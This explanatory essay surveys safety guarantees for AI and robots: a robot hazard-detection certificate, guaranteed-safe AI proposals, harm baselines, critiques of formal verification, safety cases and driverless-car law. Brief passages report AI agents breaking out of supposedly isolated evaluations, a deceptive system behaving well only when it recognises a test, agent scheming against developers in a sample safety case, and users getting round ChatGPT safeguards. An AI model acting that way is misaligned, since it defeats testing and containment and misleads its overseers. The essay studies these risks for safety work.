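Ravichandran and colleagues also give a probabilistic guarantee that the robot will complete at least 90 per cent of its trajectories without entering an unsafe region. It depends on several assumptions besides the model of the robot's motion:

- The robot starts at least 4 metres from any undetected unsafe region.
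- An update of the map never declares the robot's current position unsafe.
- Each reading of the scene detects an unsafe region with a probability of about 75 per cent, whatever the context.
- The robot gets three such readings while it travels 4 metres.

The 75 per cent is a cautious estimate from a test on 100 images, in which the model labelled unsafe regions correctly 85 per cent of the time. If the readings are independent, the probability of missing a hazard three times in a row is 0.25³, or about 1.6 per cent. But a model that fails to recognise an unusual warning sign may fail every time, in which case three readings are no better than one. The researchers concede that assuming independence is not conservative in such cases. They describe reserving a third of the permitted risk for contexts in which the model fails, but the calculation in their appendix reserves none. They say the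 certificate would fall to 75 per cent if all the misses occurred in such contexts.

The assumption of three readings is also doubtful. At 0.35 metres per second, covering 4 metres takes 11.4 seconds, which is enough for three readings if each takes about 3 seconds. The measured average was 4.37 seconds, which leaves time for only two. Even if misses are independent, the chance of missing both times is 6.25 per cent.

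A smaller version of the model labelled only 67 per cent of unsafe regions correctly but needed 2.2 seconds per reading, which leaves time for five readings. If misses are independent, then at the measured rates the smaller model has a 0.4 per cent chance of missing a hazard five times in a row, against a 2.3 per cent chance that the larger one misses it twice. This comparison does not justify choosing the smaller model without checking whether it repeatedly misses the same hazards.

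The image test also measured only whether the model proposed the right rules. Most of the failures on the real robot happened because CORE placed the regions incorrectly on the floor, which the test did not measure. The images came from the researchers' own test environments, so the detection rate may not hold in a kitchen or on a building site.

In simulation, CORE stopped 28 of 30 unsafe tasks (about 93 per cent), which Ravichandran and colleagues say supports the certificate. With so few trials, the true rate could lie anywhere between about 78 and 99 per cent (with 95 per cent confidence). The real robot had 13 successes in 15 trials, which gives a range of about 60 to 98 per cent. Even these ranges are too narrow for a claim about new places, because the simulated trials repeated only six situations and the real ones only three. The vision-language model was Gemma 3, an open model from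 2025 that the researchers compressed to run on modest hardware. Later models may well recognise more hazards, but each would need its own detection rate and a new certificate.

### Coverage and inspection

Nobody had told the robot about the cones or the forklift, yet CORE's results were within two trials of those achieved with rules supplied by people who knew each scene. This is a substantial gain in coverage, because no practical list of hand-written rules could anticipate every such arrangement.

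Nobody can review CORE's safe set before the robot uses it, because the model writes new rules every few seconds. A regulator therefore has no fixed clearance to debate in the way they could debate the braking limits in RSS. The rules are at least readable, and each comes with a short justification, which let investigators see that the model had overlooked the sign in the hospital. That is much better than a failure set defined over 544 unlabelled numbers.

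CORE sets even the size of the region AROUND an object in pixels rather than metres, so the system nowhere specifies a fixed clearance, such as the one metre an engineer might want to guarantee around every forklift. It widens the object's outline with a 50-pixel kernel, which adds roughly 25 pixels on each side. For the simulated camera, that is about 27 centimetres at a distance of 3 metres and 64 centimetres at 7 metres.

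Designers can set such numbers themselves and use software only to identify the objects. *Safe-SAGE* (Yang, Bena and colleagues, 2026) does this for a four-legged robot that walks among people. The robot keeps farther from people than from furniture, and the researchers tune the settings for each class by hand. Anyone can inspect and change those settings, but they cover only the listed classes. A margin around each cone also would not represent the fact that a row of cones closes off an area.

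A designer can also keep a hand-written constraint and use inferred rules only to remove states from the safe set it defines. Feng and colleagues do this by taking the smaller of the physical margin and the margin derived from language. If the language model misses a hazard, the robot still has to avoid the obstacles on its map. CORE's model has more influence because it also specifies which surfaces count as safe. If it misclassified a frozen pond as pavement, it would add the pond to the safe set.

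Removing states also made the real robot fail 2 of its 15 harmless tasks, because some rules were too strict or in the wrong place. At higher speeds, a smaller set may not be control-invariant. A slow robot can stop when a new region appears ahead of it, but a car at 20 metres per second travels 87 metres in the 4.37 seconds that CORE's model takes to process a scene.

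## Safety specifications for general-purpose AI

The robot that used CORE could cause harm only by going somewhere it shouldn't. A general-purpose AI system can also write software, advise patients or order DNA from a laboratory, and none of these tasks has a measure of safety equivalent to the robot's distance from a wall. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) nevertheless calls for developers of highly capable systems to provide guarantees of the same form as the corridor robot's.

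They doubt that testing is enough. Testers examined ChatGPT for several months, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. The researchers also point to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, against fewer than 0.4 per cent per decade once engineers had a better theory of structures. (Better steel and regular inspections must have helped too.)

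### World model, specification and verifier

A *guaranteed safe* system comes with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The formal definition has four parts:

- The *policy* π chooses an action on the basis of everything the system has observed and done so far.
- The *world model* m gives, for each state and action, one or more probability distributions over what happens next.
- The *specification* ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, such as the probability that the policy never causes harm.
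- The *verifier* V calculates that number, or a range that contains it.

The system is guaranteed safe if V(π, m) lies within permitted limits, for example above 0.9999.

The world model may give several distributions because some probabilities are unknown. For example, nobody can say how likely a stranger is to follow advice, so the model can list everything the stranger might do without assigning probabilities. The verifier then has to check every possibility. RSS similarly assumes that the car in front may brake at any rate up to b₂.

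Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each component by how much safety each method would provide if it worked. The table shows three levels from each ranking.

| Component | Low | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification holds in every possible world |
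| Specification | 2: rules in ordinary language, which an AI system interprets | 4: logical rules that rely on neural networks to recognise things | 7: everything that people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever | 10: a sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

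On the specification scale, a robot constitution is at level 2 and the corridor robot's hand-written rule is at level 3. The researchers hold that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. But if a level 10 verifier uses a level 1 world model, its proof applies only to the simulator.

They also calculate how errors in the model add up. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an agent that takes 1,000 steps, an ε of one in 1,000 guarantees only a 37 per cent probability of safety. To guarantee 99 per cent, ε must be about one in 100,000.

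This ε has to hold for the actions the agent chooses, which are not a random sample. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that planning can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. If a model wrongly rates one in a thousand dangerous plans as excellent, a planner that considers 5,000 dangerous plans will find about five with this error and may well rank them first.

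Designers may also be unsure which world model is right. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues address this by looking for theories that are plausible given the data but predict a high risk. Suppose an agent proposes a change to a water-treatment plant, and three theories fit the plant's records.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted chance of harm |
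|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.01% |
| B | 9.9% | 2% |
| C | 0.1% | 100% |

The average chance of harm is about 0.3 per cent. A cautious verifier would instead use the worst prediction from any plausible theory. If the threshold for plausibility is a probability of 1 per cent, the verifier reports a 2 per cent chance of harm. If the threshold is 0.1 per cent, it reports 100 per cent and blocks the change. The designers have to choose this threshold, and the bound fails if the true theory is below it or missing from the table. Bengio and colleagues leave the definition of harm open, requiring only that harm either happens or does not.

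### Where specifications come from

Engineers already know how to write specifications for many narrow tasks. If an AI system translates a program into another language, they can require the new program to behave like the old one and to be free of certain kinds of security flaw. It is much harder to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, because the effect of advice depends on who receives it and what they do with it. Dalrymple and colleagues consider forbidding only advice that the system "believes" to be harmful, but engineers would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network.

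One option is to learn the specification from data about people's preferences. However, even unlimited data usually fit several sets of preferences, and the result is typically a neural network that nobody can read. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes a method that produces readable rules, such as "Avoid pushing boxes toward walls", using only a yes-or-no signal about whether each step was dangerous. Someone who can supply these signals may not be able to write the rules because, according to the paper, it is easier to recognise a dangerous step than to explain why it is dangerous or what the agent should do instead. The rules will still omit any danger that the reviewer doesn't notice.

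Designers could also use a proxy, something measurable that usually accompanies harm. But according to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A hospital system required to keep complaints low could succeed by making it hard to complain. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that systems that are better at planning may need more accurate specifications.

One suggestion is to use conservative specifications, which forbid more than necessary, such as a rule that the system must have no incentive to influence the outside world. Another is to specify the behaviour of the whole system instead of each component, so that nobody has to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

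In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed building safety up from the hardware, in what they call *provably compliant systems*. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the chips. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want sensors, memory and processors with proofs based on physics, including a proof that each part reveals tampering. Engineers would then combine these parts, and their proofs, into larger systems. Some useful specifications for such systems are short. For example, a specification could require a computer to refuse logins without the right credentials, a DNA synthesiser to be unable to make certain pathogens, or an AI chip to stop working outside a given area or after a given date.

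Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two candidates give different results. For example, Smith's first two factoring rules give different results for 1 × 14. A person would still have to decide which candidate is right.

### Harm relative to a baseline

Many proposed specifications use the word "harm". Beckers, Chockler and Halpern point out in *Quantifying Harm* (2022) that the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act contained over 29 references to it. They also quote a description of the notion as "a Frankensteinian jumble".

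A common definition compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. A decision harms a person if she would have been better off without it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), which cites Richens and colleagues (2022) among others for this account, measures the harm of a decision against a default decision, the *baseline*. If Y₁ is how well the person fares under the decision and Y₀ how well she would have fared under the baseline, the expected harm is the average of

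max(0, Y₀ − Y₁)

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme on mathematical guarantees for AI. The programme's May 2026 thesis uses inaction as the baseline. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives the example of a specification that sets an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual".

Suppose an AI system has to choose one treatment for 1,000 patients with the same illness, and that somehow we know what would happen to each of them.

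| Number of patients | Untreated | Old drug | New drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | Survive | Survive | Survive |
| 150 | Die | Survive | Survive |
| 100 | Die | Die | Survive |
| 20 | Survive | Survive | Die |
| 30 | Die | Die | Die |

The new drug is best for the group as a whole, but its side effects kill 20 people who would have survived without it. The next table shows how many patients each choice harms, meaning those who die but would have survived under the baseline.

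| Choice | Deaths | Harmed, if the baseline is no treatment | Harmed, if it is the old drug | Harmed, if it is the new drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 280 | 0 | 150 | 250 |
| Old drug | 130 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| New drug | 50 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Suppose the specification limits harm to 1 per cent of patients, or 10 people. If the baseline is no treatment, the system may withhold treatment or use the old drug, but it may not use the new drug, which saves the most lives. If the baseline is one of the drugs, the system may use only that drug. A verifier could therefore correctly certify any of the three choices, depending on the baseline.

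The diagonal entries are zero because no decision can be worse than itself. Harm by omission therefore cannot be measured against a do-nothing baseline, and a system that lets 280 people die is counted as harming nobody. If the baseline is the old drug instead, withholding treatment harms 150 people. This baseline fits a hospital where patients are entitled to that drug.

The designers could subtract the number of people a choice saves from the number it kills. The new drug would then pass against every baseline, but so would any choice that killed 20 people to save 21 others. Beckers and colleagues note that even if we can measure the harm to each person, we still have to combine those harms into a total.

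In practice, nobody can fill in the first table, because each patient receives only one treatment. A large trial would show that 72 per cent survive untreated and 95 per cent survive with the new drug. These figures are consistent with the drug killing anywhere from none to 50 of the people who would have survived untreated. The trial cannot show whether the drug meets the limit of 10, so the world model has to supply an answer that no trial can check directly.

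"Doing nothing" may not be a meaningful baseline for a system that is already in control. Suppose a million homes would lose electricity if an AI controller stopped sending commands to a power grid. Relative to that baseline, a plan that cuts off 300,000 of those homes harms nobody, even if another plan would have kept them all supplied. The baseline is too lax here, though it was too strict for the new drug.

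Measuring harm against a baseline also leaves out harm that someone else would have caused. If an AI agent gives a thief a password that he would otherwise have got from a website, the victim is no worse off than without the agent.

Following Beckers and colleagues, Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition that adds a *default utility*, meaning how well things normally go in the situation. An event causes harm if the outcome is worse than the default and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. If the default for the patients is survival, withholding treatment harms 250 people, the old drug harms 100 and the new drug harms 20. This definition counts omissions, but every choice now harms somebody, so no system could satisfy a rule against causing any harm. If the default is death, because people with this illness normally die, no choice harms anyone. Dalrymple and colleagues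 call the definition a starting point and admit that including it in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

### Missing models of bodies and societies

Critics argue that for the most serious AI threats, the world models that such proofs need do not exist. The argument has five steps.

1. To prove something about outcomes in the world, engineers need an accurate model of whatever produces those outcomes.
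2. The threats people fear most, such as new pathogens and mass disinformation, do their damage through human bodies, minds and societies.
3. Nobody can model these accurately. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated a single, deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and some infections take years to run their course.
4. Even a perfect model needs data about the starting state. Scientists at Google and their collaborators have mapped about a millionth of a human brain, and the data take up 1.4 petabytes.
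5. Nobody will therefore be able to prove soon that an AI system cannot cause these kinds of damage.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving synthetic DNA safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that harm can emerge from interactions among many people and AI systems, so verifying a property of one system does not establish whether the whole is safe. The two manufacturers whose cars made different assumptions about braking had the same problem on a smaller scale.

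Defenders answer step 3 by narrowing the question. A DNA synthesiser could refuse any order that contains a sequence from a list of known pathogens. The proof would then only involve comparing strings of letters, with no biology. This seems a good answer, but it guarantees only that the machine cannot make anything on the list, not that it cannot make anything dangerous. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* contains both versions. One of its examples goes beyond checking a list, with an agent that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a limit.

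The designers could over-approximate the danger instead, by allowing only sequences that biologists already know to be harmless. This would also stop new pathogens, but the machine would be useless to a researcher who needs a new sequence.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply to the claim that the world is too complex to model. They argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out a complicated and dangerous plan, it must be possible to build a sufficiently accurate model of the world. This reply is weaker than it looks, because an attacker has to predict the effects of only one plan, whereas a verifier has to rule out every harmful one. A system can also cause an accident without an accurate model of anything. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that have to come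 from data.

Software agents raise the same difficulty. Engineers can sometimes prove that a program does what its specification requires. Proving that it never damages anyone else's computer is much harder, because a series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database, and the proof would have to cover that database too. Defenders of formal guarantees would restrict the domain by limiting which systems the agent can reach. But that limit is itself an environment assumption, and it proved false in 2026, when agents broke into other organisations' systems during evaluations that OpenAI and Anthropic had assumed were isolated.

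### Feasibility and competition

Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one safety method among several, but he thinks many papers claim too much for it. One of his arguments is that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Engineers could simplify the problem by treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact, but the proof would then apply to a different network.

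Dalrymple and colleagues would let any system, however opaque, propose an output, and have a verifier check that output before anyone acts on it, so the network itself need not be verified. Safety filters already check the actions of planners they cannot inspect. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and a proof checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code. This approach works well when the output is code. Checking a business plan or medical advice requires predicting its effects, which makes the world model the difficult part.

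Hatfield-Dodds anticipates this move and objects that someone would still have to convince him that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time on *threat modelling*, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why. Defenders answer that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least requires writing them down. Engineers who model threats also write down assumptions, in less detail and with much less work. The extra work of a formal model is worthwhile only if the proof reveals problems that a careful discussion would miss, as verification did for the following distance in RSS.

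His remaining argument is about competition. He welcomes the verified software that some people hope AI will write to do the work of opaque AI systems. But he does not think it will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, so he expects some risky systems to remain. Restricting AI to being a tool would not help for long either, because anyone could turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action is best and having a robot carry out the answer.

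Developers have to pay for a full set of tests again with every new system, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect checking the next system to cost much less once developers have a good specification and good verification tools. The saving is most likely where the specification stays the same, as it does for a cryptographic library, whereas a definition of harmful advice would need revising as medicine and the law change. Tegmark and Omohundro would also use AI to extract ordinary code from what a neural network has learned, and then verify that code.

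### Limits on specifying harm

Young (2025) argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that no specification of harm can be complete, however much data and computing power are available.

1. The world, and not the specification, determines what counts as harm. Call the true verdict on an action O.
2. The verdict depends on context, so it is uncertain in advance. Its entropy H(O), which measures that uncertainty in bits, is greater than zero.
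3. A specification S gives some information about the verdict, written I(O; S).
4. Because harm is external to the specification, this information is always less than the total, so I(O; S) < H(O).

Mathematics alone guarantees only that I(O; S) is no greater than H(O). The outside temperature, like harm, is external and uncertain, yet a perfect thermometer would give all the information about it. For the strict inequality, Young must assume in step 4 that the specification always leaves something about harm unsettled. This is a plausible philosophical claim. Young remarks that doctors have not fully specified harm after thousands of years of trying.

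Even if Young is right, an incomplete specification can still be safe. We can compare two specifications for a system where half of the proposed actions are harmful, so H(O) is 1 bit.

| Specification | Information about harm | Harmful actions allowed | Harmless actions forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right verdict nine times out of ten | 0.53 bits | 10% | 10% |
| Forbids every harmful action and half of the harmless ones | 0.31 bits | None | 50% |

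Young proposes the ratio I(O; S)/H(O) as a measure of a system's alignment. The cautious specification scores lower even though it prevents all the harm, so the theorem limits how safe and how permissive a specification can be at the same time. However, designers must be certain that some actions are harmless to write the cautious specification.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about reward functions. It derives a minimum amount of information that a safe reward function must contain about the true one, and describes this amount as prohibitive in some conditions. The theorem assumes that the true values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning that spilled coffee ruins a laptop would not help predict whether spilled tea does. Real harms have more in common than this, so one rule in a specification can cover many of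 them.

Other results concern verification. *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (Young, 2026) proves that it is NP-complete to determine whether a statement correctly describes its own meaning under given constraints. No known method solves every instance quickly, though engineers routinely solve large instances of other NP-complete problems. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves the claim in its title. Defenders can accept such results because they do not need to certify every safe program. They can design programs so that their safety can be proved, and reject any that lack a proof, including some that are safe.

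*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) tentatively proposes a weaker standard, "ε-safe", which measures how hard it is to construct an input that makes the agent dangerous. Doubling the confidence in the agent's safety means that an attacker needs one more symbol or has to give the agent twice as much time. For a thousandfold increase, the attacker would need only about ten more symbols, which would be a small obstacle if they were determined.

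*The Specification Trap* (2025) attributes the difficulty to keeping the specification fixed and argues that it should stay open to revision. Revision would help when people discover a new kind of harm. But each proof applies to only one version of the specification, so someone has to redo or at least recheck the proof after every change. Until then, the system either stops or runs without a guarantee.

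Young's alternative is to limit what a machine can physically do. A circuit breaker trips when the current is too high, regardless of the software's commands, and similar devices could cap a robot's speed, force and reach. Designers can specify these limits without defining harm. Such limits would reduce the damage a household robot could do, but they would not protect against bad medical advice.

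### How ARIA's programme changed

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme tried to put much of this agenda into practice. Under its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It would then use this success to help persuade people that powerful AI should act only through a *gatekeeper*, which checks each output against a specification.

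In November 2025 the programme cancelled its selection of a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple, then its director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme planned instead to extend its toolkit for writing models, specifications and proofs. His preferred demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

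By May 2026 Nora Ammann had become programme director. In her thesis, she reports that ARIA moved £18 million from the cancelled work to the toolkit. She drops the gatekeeper as a political goal because timely international agreement on it had become less likely. Her new aim is to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. She cites HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified software, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a manned helicopter.

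Neither director gives the difficulty of defining harm as a reason for the change. Still, starting with a firewall avoids most of the critics' objections, because engineers can define exactly which messages it should let through. A successful firewall would therefore be little evidence about guarantees for medical advice. For models of epidemics or the climate, Ammann suggests that engineers may have to verify consistency instead of correctness. "Consistency" is close to the word Smith preferred in 1985.

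According to the thesis, AI agents will write most of the proofs. Ammann writes that as they do, the trust base "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Nobody has to read an agent's code once a reliable checker has accepted its proof, but people still have to read the specification and the assumptions. ARIA therefore also funds tools that help people find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

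### Assumptions in a safety case

Developers who cannot prove that a system is safe can write a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs. Developers writing one would have to state their assumptions before they know exactly what the finished model can do.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a sample safety case for a fictional company, RobotCorp, that uses an AI agent to write code. One claim is that the probability of harm without human malice is below 1 in 20,000. Half of this limit, 1 in 40,000, is allotted to mistakes and half to *scheming*, in which the agent secretly works against its developers. The argument about mistakes is left to a separate safety case. Anyone who relies on the overall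 figure therefore assumes that this other case will be written and will succeed.

The scheming branch covers harm through the code the agent writes and harm it causes directly on the company's systems. The draft has not yet divided the limit of 1 in 40,000 between the two, and its claim about the code uses all of it. If direct harm received the same allowance, the total for scheming would be 1 in 20,000, which would leave no allowance for mistakes.

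Testing could in principle support such a figure. To be 95 per cent confident that the probability of failure is below 1 in 40,000 per run, the company would need about 120,000 independent test runs without a failure. It would also have to assume that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well only during it, in which case no number of successful runs would support the claim.

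## Who decides what counts as safe enough

RobotCorp set its own limit of 1 in 20,000, but manufacturers of driverless cars increasingly have to meet a government's definition of safe enough. By October 2026 the main definitions differed in what the car is compared with, whose risk counts and who judges the result, so a car could meet one but not another.

### Four legal definitions

In Great Britain, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the Secretary of State for Transport to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles have to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and the roads have to be safer with them than without them. Meeting the second aim depends on which journeys the vehicles replace as well as on how they drive. If driverless taxis mostly attract people who used to take the bus, they could drive as well as any careful human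 and still increase deaths, because travelling by bus is much safer than by car.

The government's draft statement of June 2026 sets the standard at equivalence with careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a stricter one. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), which explains the draft, describes "careful and competent" as a higher standard than average, since average drivers include the distracted and the drunk. The draft's ten principles describe behaviour, such as responding to hazards and adapting to the weather. People who attended government workshops also described good driving in terms of behaviour, but often found the phrase "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous. The Dutch vehicle authority defines such a driver more concretely for lane-keeping systems, as one good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

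The department decided against a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Too few driverless vehicles operate in Britain to show whether they meet such a target, and collision rates vary between types of road. Collision data would also become available only after the Secretary of State had authorised the vehicle. According to *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), a ministerial statement, the final statement of safety principles will go before Parliament in 2027.

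The United Nations regulation on automated driving systems uses nearly the same phrase, "a competent and careful human driver". According to a session report on the website GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained that the regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests. *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), a British proposal from May 2026, would have each manufacturer explain how it applies the phrase. One company might compare its system with a model of a reference driver, and another might assess behaviour. An approval authority then decides whether to accept the explanation.

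The UN's vehicle forum adopted the regulation on 24 June 2026, but it is not yet in force. A notice dated 30 July gives participating countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do (United Nations, 2026). The forum also adopted a companion text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which countries can use as a basis for their own rules. Bennett Jones expects Canada to update its standards in the coming years (*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

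In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines a risk as unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria, and an approval authority assesses the evidence. In a footnote, the Commission suggests a criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, or one in 10 million hours, which is a hundred times the rate Mobileye's researchers set as their target. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify it.

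Even the EU's figure is hard to demonstrate. To be 95 per cent confident of meeting it, a company would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death. The EU's small-series scheme for driverless vehicles lets a company register up to 1,500 vehicles of one type per year. A fleet of that size, with each car driving ten hours a day, would take five and a half years to complete those hours.

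Federal law in the United States does not define a model driver against which to judge automated vehicles. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act is meant to protect the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, and of death or injury in them, but it does not define "unreasonable". Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, none of which tests how well a car drives itself. The regulator, NHTSA, can investigate later if it suspects a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, and the courts settle disputes. In 1975 a federal appeals court held that a significant number of failures, meaning more than a trivial number, can establish a defect. NHTSA does not have to show that the vehicle is worse than a human driver.

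| Definition | What it compares | Whose risk counts | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Act and draft statement | The vehicle with careful and competent drivers, and the roads with and without such vehicles | All road users, with some protection for each group | The Secretary of State, before authorisation and in yearly reports |
| UN regulation | The system with a competent and careful driver | Depends on how the manufacturer applies the comparison | An approval authority, from the manufacturer's safety case and tests |
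| EU regulation | Overall risk with that of a manually driven vehicle in similar service | Occupants and other road users together | An approval authority, using criteria that the manufacturer sets |
| US statute | Nothing fixed; it asks whether a defect poses an unreasonable risk | The public | The manufacturer first, then NHTSA and the courts |

### A fleet that halves deaths and kills more cyclists

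The next table uses invented figures to compare how many people would die over the same total driving distance with two kinds of human driver and two automated fleets.

| People killed | Average drivers | Careful and competent drivers | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 60 | 36 | 20 | 35 |
| Pedestrians | 30 | 18 | 15 | 22 |
| Cyclists | 10 | 6 | 15 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 50 | 65 |

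Fleet A causes half as many deaths as average drivers, so it passes a test of average risk. Its total is also lower than that of careful and competent drivers. But it kills 50% more cyclists than average drivers do, so it fails a test that no group be made worse off. Fleet B passes that test because every group is safer with it than with average drivers, but its total of 65 deaths is too high for the careful and competent standard.

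The EU's definition adds all the risks together, so fleet A would pass if manually driven vehicles in similar service had the average drivers' record. The regulation forbids designers to put the lives of people inside the vehicle above those outside, and requires the car to take account of how vulnerable others are when it avoids a collision. These rules govern what the car does in an emergency but set no limit on cyclists' deaths. In the United States, NHTSA could investigate fleet A if its software often failed to detect cyclists, regardless of how many other lives the fleet saved.

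The British draft goes further than the EU's definition by requiring vehicles to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". It does not define "disproportionate". One person could argue that a 50 per cent increase is obviously disproportionate, and another that five more deaths among cyclists are proportionate to 55 fewer among everyone else. PACTS (2024), a briefing from a British road-safety group, describes the government's earlier plan for a principle aimed at ensuring that the vehicles do not adversely affect vulnerable road users. That wording would clearly count against fleet A, but the draft's might allow it.

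The result also depends on how the company divides people into groups. If it reports pedestrians and cyclists together as "vulnerable road users", their deaths fall from 40 to 30 and fleet A makes no group worse off. Cyclist deaths could also rise from 10 to 15 while the risk per kilometre fell, if people cycled twice as far because the streets felt safer.

Comparing a fleet with the wrong drivers can also make it look good. A fleet that works only on slow city streets in dry weather should have fewer deaths per kilometre than drivers nationwide, even if it drives no better than they do. The British draft therefore requires comparisons with similar places and circumstances, and with drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who obey the traffic rules. That is fair to the public, but such drivers are hard to find in accident statistics, which mostly group all drivers together.

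### What a safety case contains

A manufacturer uses a safety case to present its definition of safety, its assumptions and its evidence to a regulator. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that the safety organisation UL first published in 2020, sets out what such a case must cover. It lists topics that engineers tend to forget and requires an independent assessment, but it does not set an acceptable level of risk or prescribe particular tests. It also calls for *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements that show whether a claim in the case still holds once the vehicle is in use.

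Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) show how to build the argument in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. For fleet A, the top claim would be that the fleet is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The company would attach a definition of sufficiently safe, perhaps "fewer deaths in total than average human drivers", and a separate argument that this definition is acceptable. In that second argument, it would have to defend the extra deaths among cyclists. SACE does not help with that defence. Hawkins and colleagues treat the definition as an input from legal and ethical work, and note that people may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous system than from an equivalent non-autonomous one.

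The claim then divides into two, one for the conditions in which the fleet is meant to drive itself and one for everything outside them. For the first, the company lists the hazardous situations, writes operating rules that deal with them, and shows that each level of the design meets those rules. At marked points it must also justify its confidence, for instance by arguing that the list of hazards is complete. A proof about following distances could support one of the lower claims, but its assumed limit on how hard other cars brake would need separate evidence.

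A reviewer could start with the parts that the company chose:

- Will the cars drive only on the roads, at the hours and in the weather that the case covers, and what do they do if they end up elsewhere?
- Which human drivers did the company use for comparison, and would the result change with others?
- Has anyone calculated the result separately for cyclists, children and other groups?
- Which assumption would do most damage if it were false, and how soon would the company find out?
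- Who searched for hazards, and what did they find that nobody expected?
- What result would have made the company withdraw its claim?

Critics say that safety cases bias the engineers who prepare them. Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that engineers who have to show that a system is safe will tend to collect evidence that it is, and that they should instead search for ways it could be unsafe. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft. One caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that a competent safety case would have exposed the danger. The people who prepared the existing one had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they left about 40 per cent of the hazards open.

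Defenders reply that this was a badly written case and that a reviewer from outside the company might well have noticed the open hazards. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but he proposed making them shorter and calling them "risk cases". The alternative to a written argument is often a checklist, which can be filled in just as carelessly and doesn't explain why its items are enough. The defenders' case is reasonable, but even an outside reviewer mostly sees evidence that the company chose to collect.

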